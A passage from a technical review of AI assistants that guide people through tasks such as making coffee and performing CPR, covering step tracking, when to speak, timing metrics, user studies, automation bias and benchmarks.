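Because the planner runs only after an interruption, the plan stays unchanged when the fast model misses a deviation. Kundu and colleagues try to prevent this by training the fast model on roughly equal numbers of silent moments and interruptions, and by weighting errors on interruptions twice as heavily. The fast model still misses about one in five deviations when it uses the system's own plan, as it would with a real user, although they cite the 99.6% detection rate as evidence that few get through.

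If the user skips the rinse and adds the grounds without an interruption from the fast model, the plan still lists the rinse as the current step and a wet filter as the sign that it is finished. When the user wets the grounds, the filter gets wet too. The fast model may then treat the rinse as complete and tell the user to add the grounds, which are already in the filter. This interruption finally starts the planner, but its eight-second clip doesn't show that the user put the grounds into a dry filter.

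A developer could reduce the risk by also running the planner at fixed intervals. Running it every 20 seconds would add 12 runs to a four-minute brew. The planner would also need a record of what the user had done since the last update, to compare with the plan. In the example, the record would show the grounds going in with no rinse before them, so the planner could drop the rinse and move on to the 30-second wait.

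## When should the assistant speak, and when should it stay silent?

An assistant can track the task state correctly, keep its plan up to date and still speak at the wrong moments. When the user finishes rinsing the filter, it could give the next instruction, say "good" or say nothing. Many systems follow a fixed rule, such as giving the next instruction whenever a step ends, but human instructors don't.

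### What human instructors do

*FLUID*, from November 2026, annotates 115 sessions in which a remote instructor watched through the user's camera and talked them through a task. In the 43 sessions from the WTaG collection, people received the recipe beforehand and made coffee, mug cakes or pinwheels at their own pace. In the other 72, from HoloAssist, users knew less and relied on the instructor for each step.

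An intervention counts as necessary when silence would leave the user stuck, heading for a mistake or missing something they need to know. An optional one, such as "nice", doesn't affect whether the user carries on correctly.

| What followed a completed step | WTaG (418 steps) | HoloAssist (649 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary guidance | 12.9% | 65.9% |
| Optional guidance | 17.5% | 12.2% |
| Nothing | 69.6% | 21.9% |

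The end of a step is a poor reason to speak unless the assistant also knows how much the user needs to be told. WTaG instructors said nothing after about 70 of every 100 completed steps, whereas an assistant that always gave the next instruction would have spoken each time. An assistant that spoke only when asked would leave many HoloAssist users stuck, since under a third of the necessary interventions in HoloAssist responded to something the user had said, compared with about two-thirds in WTaG.

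These percentages are a better measure of what instructors did than of what users needed. The annotation rules normally count an instruction after a completed step as necessary, even if the user would have managed without it. A language model assigned 91% of the necessity labels for HoloAssist. The researchers left out HoloAssist sessions that consisted mostly of repeated next-step instructions, so the share for the whole collection may be higher.

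Human instructors aren't always good examples either. Annotators working with Zhang and colleagues rated a small sample of dialogues for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4. The HoloAssist instructors averaged 2.62, below the 3.40 for dialogues that a language model wrote for the same videos. The WTaG instructors averaged 3.60, so their frequent silence is the better example to follow. But silence isn't always appropriate, and Chen notes that even the HoloAssist instructors stepped in immediately for critical mistakes.

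### When a message is useful

*FLUID* describes an intervention by why it happens, whether the user needs it, when it is useful and what it contains. Suppose the user tips whole coffee beans into the filter. The sight of the beans triggers an intervention, and this is "necessary" because the coffee will fail without a warning. The intervention is useful until the water goes in, and it contains a correction telling the user to grind the beans.

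For a message the user hasn't asked for, annotators mark the first sign that it may be needed, the moment the evidence becomes clear, and the last moment the message is useful. The window for speaking closes when the user finishes the action, starts to correct it, or reaches a point where the assistant would have to say something else. It also closes if the conversation moves on as though the instructor had already spoken. The window for a reply opens when the user stops talking.

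In one WTaG session, a user picked up a fork instead of a knife. The first sign of the mistake came at 81.2 seconds, and the fork was recognisable at 82.8. The instructor began to speak half a second later, and the user was reaching for the knife at 85.4, about four seconds after the first sign and before the instructor had finished the sentence.

The timing score is highest when the evidence becomes clear. Before that moment, it is:

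score = 1 − 0.7 × (time left until the evidence is clear / time from first sign to clear evidence)²

After that moment, it is:

score = √cos(90° × time since the evidence became clear / time from clear evidence to the end of the window)

A message outside the window scores zero. Suppose the user holds a bag of whole beans over the filter at 0 seconds, the beans land in it at 4 seconds, and the user starts pouring water at 14 seconds. The assistant says, "Those beans need grinding first."

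| Start of the message | Timing | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | At the first sign | 0.30 |
| 2 s | Early | 0.83 |
| 4 s | When the evidence is clear | 1.00 |
| 9 s | Late | 0.84 |
| 13 s | Just before the water | 0.40 |
| 14 s | Too late | 0 |

The penalty depends on how much of the window has passed, so a five-second delay lowers the score only slightly here but would have been too late to correct the fork. The score uses the same curve for all unprompted messages. It penalizes early messages lightly, which suits warnings but could also reward an assistant for giving the next instruction too soon. An assistant that said "add the grounds" halfway between the first sign that the rinse was ending and its actual end would still score 0.83.

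To check the windows, three of the researchers rated 79 WTaG messages from 0 to 10 at each of six possible start times. *FLUID*'s windows agreed better with the ratings than the fixed window used by Zhang and colleagues, which runs from six seconds before the human instructor's message to three seconds after it. The average F1 for acceptable and unacceptable times was 0.788 for *FLUID*'s windows and 0.713 for the fixed one. But the improvement came almost entirely from replies, because the fixed window accepts some that start while the user is still talking. For unprompted messages, the two were about equal (0.781 and 0.773).

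The timing score differed from the average rating by 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. A score that rose and fell in straight lines differed by 0.23, and one that gave full marks anywhere in the window differed by 0.26. These results support giving partial credit, but the raters were all members of the research team, and none of them was cooking while rating.

### How well assistants choose their moments

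*FLUID*'s main measure, timely correctness, is the average timing score over all necessary interventions, where a missing message or one with the wrong content scores zero. For unprompted guidance, the team's system, FLUID-Agent, scored 0.046 on WTaG and 0.062 on HoloAssist. None of the four other systems, including Google's Gemini 3.8 Live, scored above 0.063 on either. The human instructors scored 0.921 and 0.881.

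The human scores are inflated because the instructors' own messages are the reference, so their content always matches. A second instructor watching the same video would probably say some things differently and score lower. It is therefore uncertain how large the gap between people and machines is.

Another test on WTaG separated some of the causes. The researchers first told two models when to speak, then added the type of event that called for a message, and finally a short description of what had happened, but never the message itself. The table shows timely correctness for unprompted guidance from Gemini and JoyAI, a model from the Chinese company JD.

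| What the model received | JoyAI | Gemini 3.8 Live |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 0.023 | 0.063 |
| The moment to speak | 0.127 | 0.259 |
| The moment and the type of event | 0.119 | 0.273 |
| The moment, the type and a description | 0.178 | 0.354 |

Telling Gemini when to speak quadrupled its score. The test also kept the models silent at all other times, so the timing information may not account for the whole gain. Even when given the right moment and a description of the event, Gemini missed most of the available credit, so it must often have said the wrong thing or started too late.

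In a simpler version of FLUID-Agent, the language model decided directly every two seconds whether to say something. This version spoke unprompted about 15 times a minute on WTaG and 17 times on HoloAssist, compared with fewer than two for the full system. More than 60% of the simpler version's messages repeated an earlier one word for word, and it talked over the user for at least 75% of the time the user was speaking.

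Yet its timely correctness was higher than the full system's, at 0.119 on WTaG and 0.171 on HoloAssist. An assistant that talks constantly will sometimes say the right thing at the right time, and its other messages don't affect timely correctness. But its intervention precision, the share of messages that match a necessary or optional intervention within that intervention's time window, was 2.0% for unprompted messages on WTaG, compared with 7.2% for the full system.

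All these tests used teacher forcing, so a bad instruction couldn't affect later decisions. Because the users were recorded, they couldn't be misled or tell the assistant to be quiet. The researchers acknowledge that an instructor's silence doesn't prove that speaking would have been wrong. They didn't label moments when an assistant must stay silent, and they leave a full treatment of overlapping speech to later work.

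### How systems make the choice

At every video frame, ProAssist, a model by Zhang and colleagues, estimates the probability of a token that means "say nothing". The model stays silent if that probability exceeds a threshold and writes a message otherwise. Raising the threshold makes it speak more often, so it misses fewer moments when it should speak but produces more unwanted messages.

Because silence is correct at nearly every frame, a model can do well in training by hardly ever speaking. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained ProAssist to decide when to speak using every frame that needed a message but only a tenth of the silent frames. This raised its F1 for matching the reference dialogue only slightly, from 32.9 to 34.4 out of 100. When they used 1% of the silent frames, the model produced more of the reference messages (33.0%, up from 25.9%), but the share of its own messages that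 matched fell from 49.6% to 35.9%.

With more visual detail (ten tokens per frame instead of one), ProAssist described the user's actions much better, with an F1 of 66 instead of 51, but its F1 for guidance stayed at about 33. Giving it the recipe raised the guidance score to about 36. The training data may also limit its timing, because a language model wrote the dialogues from timestamped descriptions of the videos, so ProAssist learned when to speak from that model's guesses.

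Another approach separates the decision to speak from writing the message. *Ambient @ EgoProactive 2026* (2026) describes a competition entry that had to interrupt or stay silent after each video clip of about eight seconds. It made the choice with a single token, which gave the developers a threshold to adjust. Compared with generating the whole response, this raised the average F1 for the two choices by 0.249.

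These systems produce text, but speaking a message aloud takes time, as the correction about the fork shows. Zhang and colleagues note that they don't model this duration. *EgoVoice* (2026) trains one model on HoloAssist recordings to decide whether to speak, when to start and what to say.

*Pro²Assist* uses a model that reasons explicitly about whether the user needs help. The model first identifies the current step and whether the user has just started it, is in the middle of it, is about to finish it or is moving on. If it then decides that help is needed, it writes a message for the user's glasses. The software hides the message if the step and status are the same as in the previous prediction. It marks a step as completed only when another step dominates the recent predictions.

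In a test on the glasses, removing these two checks reduced both step recognition and the timing score by more than 20%. But the system compares each prediction only with the one before it, so if the model alternates between "in the middle" and "about to finish" while the user rinses the filter, each change can allow another message through.

FLUID-Agent records which evidence it has already mentioned, so it raises the same point only once per visit to a step. It speaks unprompted to correct a mistake, coach the user through a detail such as an amount, help someone who is stuck, or give the next instruction. It skips that instruction if the user has already heard it or has started the next step. For example, if the user reaches for the ground coffee straight after the rinse, the assistant has no reason to say "add the grounds".

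### What users noticed

The *Pro²Assist* study asked 20 people to make tea, a quesadilla, a hot dog or a sandwich while wearing the glasses. Sixty percent had never done the task before. 90% said the system was useful, 40% rated its timing as excellent and 55% as acceptable. Nobody made the same dish without the system for comparison, so the ratings don't show whether it reduced mistakes.

Some participants noticed the assistant giving instructions too early. One was still scooping peanut butter when "it said the step was done and to move on." The participants who reported such interruptions found them acceptable because most were early reminders of something they would soon need. That tolerance may not extend to harder tasks or spoken instructions. An early instruction does little harm when someone is making a sandwich, and text at the edge of one's view is easier to ignore than a voice.

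*AROMA* (Ning, Seo and colleagues, 2025) tested a spoken cooking assistant with eight blind or low-vision people, for whom a display is less useful. Participants wore a phone on their chest, and every two seconds the software compared the camera's view with a video recipe. They could ask questions and describe what they felt, smelled or tasted.

Participants valued unprompted warnings that were precise and well timed. The assistant warned one participant who was about to add miso paste to a soup before the tofu, and others who had forgotten to fold a pizza crust over the cheese. A cook might not discover such mistakes by touch until much later.

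The same feature annoyed people when they had changed the recipe on purpose. One participant skipped a cutting step because it was difficult, and the assistant still told them to do it. Another complained about a delay, saying the assistant "confirmed a step I already did 5 seconds ago." A late confirmation is confusing when the listener can't see what it refers to, because it may seem to describe the current action.

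Participants rated the unprompted help 5.13 out of 7 for usefulness, compared with 6.00 for the answers to their questions. Nearly all of them asked what to do next at some point, so they weren't getting every instruction when they wanted it. Ning and colleagues suggest that future assistants could respond automatically at the end of a step, but note that it is often unclear when a step has ended. They also recommend letting users choose how readily the assistant interrupts.

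The study is small, and because the participants used no heat or sharp knives, it can't show how people would react to a badly timed message while using a hot pan. The assistant also answered only about two-thirds of their questions correctly. Better answers might make people more willing to accept its interruptions.

### Adapting to the user

Experience changes how much guidance people want and when they want it. In the *Pro²Assist* study, 20% of participants found the messages somewhat lengthy or excessive, and most of them had done the task before. These participants agreed with the timing and content but wanted fewer words. One experienced participant also disliked waiting for an instruction on a short, simple step.

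Making the assistant quieter wouldn't satisfy this participant if it also delayed the instructions. A better option is to show the name of the next step on the display immediately and save speech for mistakes, questions and signs that the user is stuck. A beginner could hear the full instruction as soon as the previous step ends. The rule for advancing can also set a higher penalty for interrupting someone who knows the task.

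The level of detail also determines how often the assistant speaks. *Improving Proactive AI Assistance with Hierarchical Procedural Understanding* divides tasks into phases, steps and actions. For coffee, a phase might be "get the dripper ready", a step "rinse the filter" and an action "pick up the kettle". On average, a task in its data has 4.14 phases, a phase has 3.35 steps and a step has 2.47 actions. An assistant would therefore give about four instructions per task if it announced every phase, and about 34 if it announced every action.

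The system in that work generates guidance at all three levels, and a small language model, the router, selects which level to show. If the user says "just tell me the main stages", only the router's selection changes. This worked much better than adding the request to the conversation for the guidance model to follow, scoring 57.1 points higher on a combined measure from the team's own benchmark. The researchers suggest that a long history of step-by-step messages makes the model more likely to continue in the same style.

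The history in that test came from the reference guidance, which always used the old level of detail, so switching levels may have been especially hard for the model. The router changes the level only when the user asks. An assistant could instead offer less detail after the user starts several steps without waiting for an instruction, or more after they repeatedly ask what to do next.

Someone who needs no help with one step may still need it with another, and even an expert can be too busy to listen. ProMemAssist, which both Chen and *Pro²Assist* describe, uses a model of the user's working memory to time its messages, weighing how much a message would help against how much it would disrupt. For example, if the user is counting scoops of coffee, a reminder about the wait in step 6 can come later, but a warning that the beans are still whole has to come before the user adds the water, however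 experienced they are.

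## What changes in medical and other high-risk procedures?

If an assistant warns the user about whole beans too late, the user loses a cup of coffee. In cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), which keeps blood moving in someone whose heart has stopped, a late or wrong instruction can cost a life. Bystanders who have a defibrillator, a machine that can restore a normal heartbeat with an electric shock, would do roughly this:

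1. Check whether the person responds and breathes normally.
2. Call an ambulance and send someone for the defibrillator.
3. Press on the chest 100–120 times a minute, at least 50 mm deep.
4. Attach the defibrillator's pads, while someone else keeps pressing if possible.
5. Stand clear while the machine analyses the heart rhythm.
6. If it advises a shock, check that nobody is touching the person and press the button.
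7. Go back to pressing.

A tracker built for making coffee would track the steps in this list poorly because step 3 has no natural end and step 4 overlaps with it. Step 7 also returns to step 3, and a task graph without loops can't represent that.

### What the task state has to hold

| What is different | What the assistant must also store | When it may advance |
|---|---|---|
| The shock can't be taken back | Whether anyone is touching the patient right now | Only on fresh evidence that everyone is clear |
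| Delay does harm | Time since the call and since the last compression | To compressions, even when it is still unsure |
| The rescuer's hands are busy | Who is doing what | On speech or sensor data, never on a tap |
| The patient's condition can change | Breathing, responsiveness and the treatment plan in use | After checking that the plan still fits |
| A wrong "done" hides poor treatment | Recent compression rate and depth | Never past compressions just because the user has started them |

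Some of these facts can stop being true during the procedure. A rinsed coffee filter stays rinsed, but "nobody is touching the patient" may be false two seconds later. The assistant should record the time of each observation that can change and, just before a defibrillator shock, check again that nobody is touching the patient.

The plan can also turn out to be wrong. *Real-Time Multimodal Cognitive Assistant for Emergency Medical Services* (Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues, 2024) points out that ambulance crews choose a treatment protocol and then keep making decisions as the patient's condition changes. *A Smart-Glasses for Emergency Medical Services via Multimodal Multitask Learning* (2025) adds that symptoms, vital signs and images reach the crew at different times, and that a patient may need an extra dose. The tracker must therefore estimate both which protocol applies and which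 step the crew is on. For example, if the patient starts breathing normally, "continue compressions" is the wrong instruction even if the crew did every earlier step correctly.

The assistant can still use the same rule to choose between waiting, asking and advancing, but the penalties differ sharply between steps. Suppose the penalty for unneeded compressions is 1, and the penalty for asking one more question is 2 if the heart has stopped, because of the delay, and 0.1 if it hasn't. Starting compressions is then better than asking if the probability that the heart has stopped is above 0.31. Before the shock, the assistant should be at least as cautious as before the final pour of the coffee, where the threshold was 0.975.

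### Guiding CPR by telephone

Emergency dispatchers already guide callers through CPR without seeing them. They ask whether the patient is awake and breathing normally, explain where to put the hands, and often have the caller count compressions aloud. The dispatcher can hear the pace from the counting but can't tell how deep the compressions are.

Most of the delay in dispatcher-guided CPR comes before the first compression. *Swedish dispatchers’ compliance with the American Heart Association performance goals* reports that dispatchers recognised a cardiac arrest after a median of 113 seconds, and that callers who followed their instructions gave the first compression after a median of 240 seconds. Only 9% of the 560 recognised arrests in which dispatchers could have guided the caller met the association's minimum standard of a guided compression within 150 seconds. *What factors delay initiation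 of bystander CPR in out-of-hospital cardiac arrest?* cites an estimate that the chance of survival falls by 10% for every minute without CPR. If each fall is 10% of the remaining chance, the chance falls by about a third in four minutes (1 − 0.9⁴).

Each question a dispatcher asks adds to this delay. *Experiences, challenges, and best practices of dispatcher-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation*, a review, reports that every 30 seconds of delay in detecting an arrest was associated with a 3% drop in good neurological recovery. At that rate, a ten-second question corresponds to a drop of about 1%. The review also found that protocols with fewer questions got callers to start CPR sooner, although targeted questions about breathing can help dispatchers recognise an arrest. An assistant should therefore ask only questions whose answers could change its next instruction.

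Leaving out steps saves even more time. In one comparison cited in *Time delays and capability of elderly to activate speaker function*, CPR instructions took 165 seconds when they covered the airway and rescue breaths, and 79 seconds when they covered only compressions. The studies in the review gave mixed results on whether patients do better without the breaths. The paper also looks at speakerphones, which free both hands for compressions while the caller listens, but older people who don't know how to switch the speaker on may lose time trying.

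Callers can follow a dispatcher's CPR instructions and still perform compressions poorly, so a dispatcher who marks a step complete on hearing "I'm doing it" can miss errors. In *Telephone-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation in a simulated environment*, six untrained people called real dispatchers about a manikin. They reliably followed simple instructions, but only two reached an adequate depth and rate, and only half of the dispatchers stressed depth. A larger simulation, *The effect of 10-min dispatch-assisted cardiopulmonary resuscitation training*, randomly assigned people to standard CPR training or a ten-minute session on working with a dispatcher. Six months later, the ten-minute group started compressions after a median of 108 seconds, compared with 129 for the standard group. The median depth was 41.5 mm in one group and 45 mm in the other, so the typical rescuer in both pressed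 too lightly.

Dispatchers also vary a good deal. *Telephone-assisted CPR*, a literature review, cites a Finnish study in which 22% of patients left hospital alive when the dispatcher handled fewer than four such calls a year, compared with over 38% when the dispatcher handled more. Practice may not have caused the difference, but such variation makes "as good as a dispatcher" an uncertain target for software.

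### Assistants for emergency crews

CognitiveEMS, built by Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues, takes audio and video from a responder's smart glasses. It transcribes four seconds of speech at a time, ranks the possible treatment protocols and shows the most likely one on the glasses. It then uses that protocol and the video to recognise the treatment the responder is giving, such as CPR. The four-second target came from discussions with emergency medical technicians and from the limits of the hardware. A rescuer performing CPR makes about seven compressions in four seconds.

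The system took 3.78 seconds to predict a protocol on a portable device, just within its target. Running it on a server cut this to 0.31 seconds, but crews often work where the network is poor. The speech recogniser had a word error rate of 0.29, less than half that of the earlier system used for comparison. The correct protocol was among the top three guesses 80% of the time, so a display that shows only the first guess would be right less often. Treatment recognition was 72.7% accurate and depends on the predicted protocol, so predicting the wrong protocol can also make the system misidentify what the crew is doing.

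These tests used simulated emergencies and measured accuracy and speed. They don't show whether crews treat patients better with the glasses on.

The same laboratory later recorded a much larger set of simulations, *EgoEMS* (Weerasinghe, Ge and colleagues, 2025), using chest-mounted cameras and smartwatches. It contains 233 trials from 46 emergency professionals and 16 members of the public. In some trials, an apparent stroke turned out to be something else, such as low blood sugar, and the crew had to change what it was doing. Responders' tasks also overlapped, with one person switching on the defibrillator while another did chest compressions. The benchmarks cover only the main responder, so they leave out one of the hardest parts of tracking a team.

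| Task on the EgoEMS recordings | Trained model | Qwen-2.5, without training on the task |
|---|---|---|
| Name the step in a clip already cut to length | 62.3% | 38.3% |
| Label each moment in five-second stretches of video | 61% | 55.5% |

Neither model is accurate enough to detect the end of a step on its own. An audio-only system scored 38% on the second task, probably because responders don't always say what they are doing.

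EgoEMS also tests whether a model can give the right feedback on compressions. With video and watch data combined, the F1 was 0.83 for depth but only 0.52 for rate. Dispatchers, by contrast, can hear the pace but can't judge the depth. An assistant could plausibly take the rate from the rescuer's counting and the depth from the sensors, though the EgoEMS benchmarks don't test that combination.

DARPA, the US defence research agency, has funded assistants for a wider range of work through its Perceptually-enabled Task Guidance programme. *ARGUS* (2023), which presents a tool for inspecting data from such assistants, says they should learn a task from checklists, manuals and videos, then watch through a headset and correct errors. Its examples range from following a recipe to applying a tourniquet, a tight band that stops bleeding from a limb.

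The team behind ARGUS built TIM, a headset assistant whose tasks include battlefield first aid. Its instructions include placing the tourniquet 2–3 inches above the wound. *Design and Implementation of the Transparent, Interpretable, and Multimodal (TIM) AR Personal Assistant* (2025) suggests that seeing this text may prompt users to check the distance after they finish. That leaves an important part of the step to the user. Even a well-placed tourniquet has failed if the wound keeps bleeding, so the assistant should record separately whether the band is on, whether it is in the right place, and whether the bleeding has stopped.

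Surgeons have more reason than most users to avoid touching a display, because their hands must stay sterile. *SurgeonAssist-Net* (2021) describes a model that recognises the current surgical task so that a headset can choose what to show. Mistakes matter less here than when a system gives instructions, although a wrong guess could still hide an image the surgeon needs. The paper suggests that the model could be used for guidance and training, but doesn't report testing either use in live operations.

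Evidence on simpler headset guidance is also limited. *Augmented Reality User Interfaces for First Responders* (2025), a review, found 27 papers with some form of guidance and concluded that people perceive checklists as beneficial, especially for complex or rare procedures. *Evaluating the Effects of Situated and Embedded Visualisation in Augmented Reality Guidance* (2025) describes an emergency on a manikin with 23 tasks, each with its own success condition, but it compares two ways of displaying information rather than of tracking progress.

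No published study seems to have tested a current video-language assistant while it guided someone through a medical procedure. PrISM-Tracker's wound-care tests involved real patients, but the system used a smartwatch and only estimated the current step. The most recent evidence of what happens when a tracker acts on its own estimates with vulnerable people is from 2008.

### COACH and the fading belief

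COACH guided people with dementia through washing their hands. A camera above the sink tracked the hands and the towel, and the software kept a running estimate of which of five steps the person had done and how responsive they were. It could wait, give a short or more detailed spoken prompt, add a video, or call a caregiver.

*The COACH prompting system to assist older adults with dementia through handwashing* (Mihailidis, Boger and colleagues, 2008) reports a trial of COACH with six residents of a care home in Toronto. Each was scheduled for 40 sessions over eight weeks, alternating between two-week periods with and without COACH. Among the five people with moderate dementia, the average number of steps completed without a caregiver rose from 4.4 to 4.9 out of 5. Contacts with the caregiver fell by about 60%, from 1.67 to 0.65 per session.

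Two of the five account for about 93% of that reduction. Two others hardly needed help to begin with, and the fifth ignored prompts to use soap unless a human gave them, sometimes answering, "No thank you, I don't want to". The sixth participant, who had severe dementia, completed more steps with COACH but needed the caregiver about as often. The moderate group did worse when the researchers removed COACH and recovered when they brought it back, so learning is unlikely to explain the gains. The sample is far too small to show who would benefit.

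COACH caught 147 of 165 mistakes, a recall of 0.89. It also gave 152 unnecessary prompts, just over half of all its prompts. Participants acted on only 16 of these, but this often sent them back to an earlier step, such as soaping clean hands, and they then usually needed the caregiver's help. One participant got so frustrated that she told the machine to shut up.

More than a third of the unnecessary prompts came after the person had finished all five steps. While they dried their hands, COACH's estimate drifted from "finished" back to "hands not washed", until it prompted them to use the soap. The designers built in this drift so that the system could recover if it had wrongly marked the task as finished. For example, if the model includes a 2% chance each second that the hands are no longer washed, and the camera supplies no evidence either way, the probability of "finished" falls from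 1 to 0.98³⁰ ≈ 0.55 after 30 seconds.

Mihailidis and colleagues planned to fix this by ending the guidance once the system's confidence that the user's hands were clean and dry reached a threshold. A system that guides medical procedures needs a more selective solution. Its confidence that the patient is breathing should fade quickly without new evidence, but its record that someone gave a drug should persist, or the system may prompt for a second dose.

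Missed mistakes were rarer and frustrated people less, but they disrupted the task more. If a person touched the taps without turning them, COACH could wrongly register the water as on and fail to prompt. The person was then usually unable to finish alone, even if COACH later recovered, so calling the caregiver was the right decision by then.

### When the checklist ticks itself

Pilots have used checklists that a machine ticks off for longer than any other group. *Electronic checklists* (Degani and Palmer, 1991), a NASA study, compared a paper checklist with two electronic ones. In the manual electronic version, the pilot touched each item and the computer then checked whether it was done. In the automatic version, the computer marked every item it sensed was complete without asking, and the pilot handled the rest. Twelve airline crews each used one of the three checklists in a flight simulator.

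On the last flight, a bird strike damaged both engines, the right one more severely, and a fire warning appeared for nine seconds. One of the four paper crews and five of the eight electronic crews mistakenly shut down the left engine, which was less damaged. Aviation Today (2000) reports this error for 25% of crews with paper and 75% of crews with automatic sensing, but those percentages represent only one crew and three crews. A gap that large would arise by chance about half the time. An observer in the cockpit rated the automatic group highest for communication and decision-making.

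*Electronic Checklists* (Mosier, Palmer and Degani, 1992) draws on an emergency to warn that crews may gather less information if they rely on the checklist's display of the aircraft's state instead of looking at the aircraft's own instruments. In CPR, a green tick beside "compressions" could similarly stop the rescuer from noticing how shallow the compressions had become.

Skitka's *Automation* reports stronger evidence from a larger experiment, in which 80 students performed a simplified flying task, half of them with a computer that announced events and recommended actions. Those with the computer knew that it could be wrong and that the gauges were always right. When it failed to announce six events, they missed an average of 2.44 of them, while students without it missed 0.18. When it gave six wrong instructions, they followed an average of 3.92.

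These students underestimated the computer's reliability, putting it at about 81% when it was 94%, so a warning that the assistant makes mistakes is weak protection. The computer raised their overall score from 83.7 to 88.7 correct responses out of 100, so removing it would have caused other errors. In a medical procedure, though, it matters which errors the computer prevents and which it adds, and the overall score doesn't show this.

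People may be especially prone to complacency when they are busy. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), it appears when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Someone giving two chest compressions a second has little attention left for checking the assistant.

### Safeguards from other fields

High-risk industries use safeguards that an assistant could borrow. A hold point is a place where work stops until a condition is met. In a read-back, the listener repeats an instruction so that the speaker can catch a misunderstanding. Independent verification is a second check that doesn't rely on the first.

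| Safeguard | Use in CPR | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Hold point | No instruction to shock until everyone is clear | In use in aircraft checklists; carried over to assistants by analogy |
| Read-back | "You said he's breathing normally. Is that right?" | Carried over by analogy from aviation radio |
| Independent verification | The camera and a person both check that everyone is clear | Experiments show that a second person isn't enough |
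| Handing over to a human | Connecting the rescuer to a dispatcher | COACH's small study, as one part of the system |

Boeing's electronic checklist has hold points, which are items the pilot cannot pass until sensors show that the aircraft is in the right state. *Safety Benefits of Electronic Checklists* (Boorman, 2001) analysed two decades of airline accidents and argued that such checklists reduce or eliminate several errors common with paper, including skipped items. The paper came from Boeing and did not report a trial.

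A hold point in the wrong place would be dangerous. An assistant that delayed compressions until it could see the patient's chest might let the patient die. In CPR, a hold belongs before the shock, and compressions should continue while the rescuers prepare for it. Clarissa's optional check before crucial steps relied only on the astronaut's confirmation, but an assistant with a camera can also look for a hand on the patient. If the view is blocked, it should tell the rescuers to check for themselves instead of assuming that everyone is clear.

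Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that a computer failed to announce and to follow its wrong instructions. Training people about these errors made them less likely to follow wrong instructions, but no less likely to miss events. Two people looking at the same display can both be misled by it. A better second check uses different evidence, such as what the rescuer sees by looking directly at the patient before reading the assistant's conclusion.

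Even trained crews sometimes mishandle checks. Berman and Dismukes (2010), in work published by the Flight Safety Foundation, recorded 899 deviations from procedure during 60 airline flights, 194 of them in the use of checklists. Of those 194, 48 were errors in a routine where pilots set the controls from memory and then verify them against a list. If an assistant asked for confirmation at every step, users would probably mishandle those checks too, by saying "yes" out of habit. This is another reason to reserve confirmations for irreversible steps.

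Handing over to a human works only if someone is available and willing to take over. COACH could call a caregiver who was waiting in the hallway. *Optimizing Technology-Based Prompts for Supporting People Living With Dementia* describes later systems that leave more to the user, including apps in which the person presses "next", and cautions that these may not suit people who need support to press it. In CPR, the dispatcher is the natural person to take over, so the assistant should keep that call open from the start instead of waiting to call until it loses track of the user's progress.

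The ambulance crew will then need to know what has happened. Weerasinghe, Janapati and colleagues note that responders already have to reconstruct each incident from memory for a written report. A record of actions would help if it gave the time of the first compression, any long pauses and each shock, and marked whether each entry came from a sensor, the rescuer's words or the assistant's inference. The crew should ask different questions if an entry reads "shock probably delivered, camera blocked" than if it reads "shock delivered, reported by the defibrillator".

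## What do the benchmarks test, and how do current systems score?

An ambulance crew could rely on such a record only if the assistant's entries were usually right. Most evidence on how often assistants get the task state right comes from cooking and household tasks. The table lists the main datasets. The hours for WTaG, HoloAssist and CaptainCook4D come from comparisons by Bhattacharyya et al. and Liu et al.

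| Dataset | Domain | Size | Do users make mistakes? | Feedback to the user | What the test scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTaG | Cooking | 10 hours | Some | Live, from a human instructor | Guidance, in *FLUID* |
| HoloAssist | Handling and assembling objects | 166 hours | Yes | Live, from a human instructor | Mistake detection; guidance, in *FLUID* |
| CaptainCook4D | Cooking | 94.5 hours | Yes | None | Mistake detection |
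| Qualcomm Interactive Cooking | Cooking | 94 hours | Yes | Written afterwards | Completion accuracy and mistake F1 |
| Ego-MC-Bench | Cooking | 40 sessions | Yes | Live, from a human coach | Completion accuracy and mistake F1 |
| GuideMe | Cooking, object handling, daily tasks, fitness | 223.7 hours | Yes | Written afterwards by a language model | When the model speaks and what it says |
| ProactiveCoachBench | Cooking, assembly, repair, household, gardening | 1,112 test samples; about 1,500 hours with the training data | Not scored | Written afterwards by a language model | The same, at three levels of detail |

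The datasets overlap heavily, so good scores on several of them are weaker evidence than they seem. Qualcomm Interactive Cooking adds messages to the CaptainCook4D videos, and GuideMe and ProactiveCoachBench both reuse videos from CaptainCook4D and HoloAssist.

Collecting live feedback takes a lot of work. Aggarwal et al. note that HoloAssist took hundreds of hours of human effort, which is one reason researchers now use language models to write dialogue for existing videos. Live recordings show how people respond to help, but that help came from a human instructor. In all seven datasets, the user can't hear the model being tested.

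### How Qualcomm Interactive Cooking scores a session

Bhattacharyya and colleagues presented Qualcomm Interactive Cooking at the 2025 NeurIPS conference. They built it from CaptainCook4D because the cooks in that dataset make mistakes. The dataset's labels already described each action and mistake. The researchers removed the unreliable ones, marked when each mistake happened, and turned the rest into timed instructions, confirmations and alerts.

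The benchmark has two sets. In the main set, the plan lists the steps in the order the cook actually did them, so the right instruction is always the next one on the list. Its test part has 109 videos totaling 26.4 hours. In the Advanced Planning set, the plan comes from the recipe's task graph and the cook departs from it at least once, so the remaining instructions have to change. Its test part has 36 videos totaling 7.8 hours.

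Most models respond only when prompted, so the test software prompts them every five seconds, as in Chen's experiments. Completion accuracy and mistake F1 both accept answers up to 15 seconds early or late. The researchers chose this 30-second window to allow for imprecise labels. It usually covers the last quarter of one cooking step and the first quarter of the next, but many coffee steps are much shorter.

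Here is how an invented coffee session would score if the model watched each step from its true start.

| Step | True time | What the user does | What the model does | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Boil water | 0:00–2:00 | Correct | Confirms at 1:50 | On time |
| 2. Grind beans | 2:00–2:40 | Correct | Confirms at 2:15 | 25 seconds early, no credit |
| 3. Place filter | 2:40–2:50 | Correct | Confirms at 2:45 | On time |
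| 4. Rinse filter | 2:50–3:10 | Correct | Raises an alarm at 3:00, confirms at 3:10 | False alarm, no credit |
| 5. Add grounds | 3:10–3:30 | Adds only half of them | Raises an alarm at 3:35, then moves on | Mistake caught |
| 6. Wet and wait | 3:30–4:00 | Waits only 10 seconds | Confirms at 4:00 | Mistake missed |
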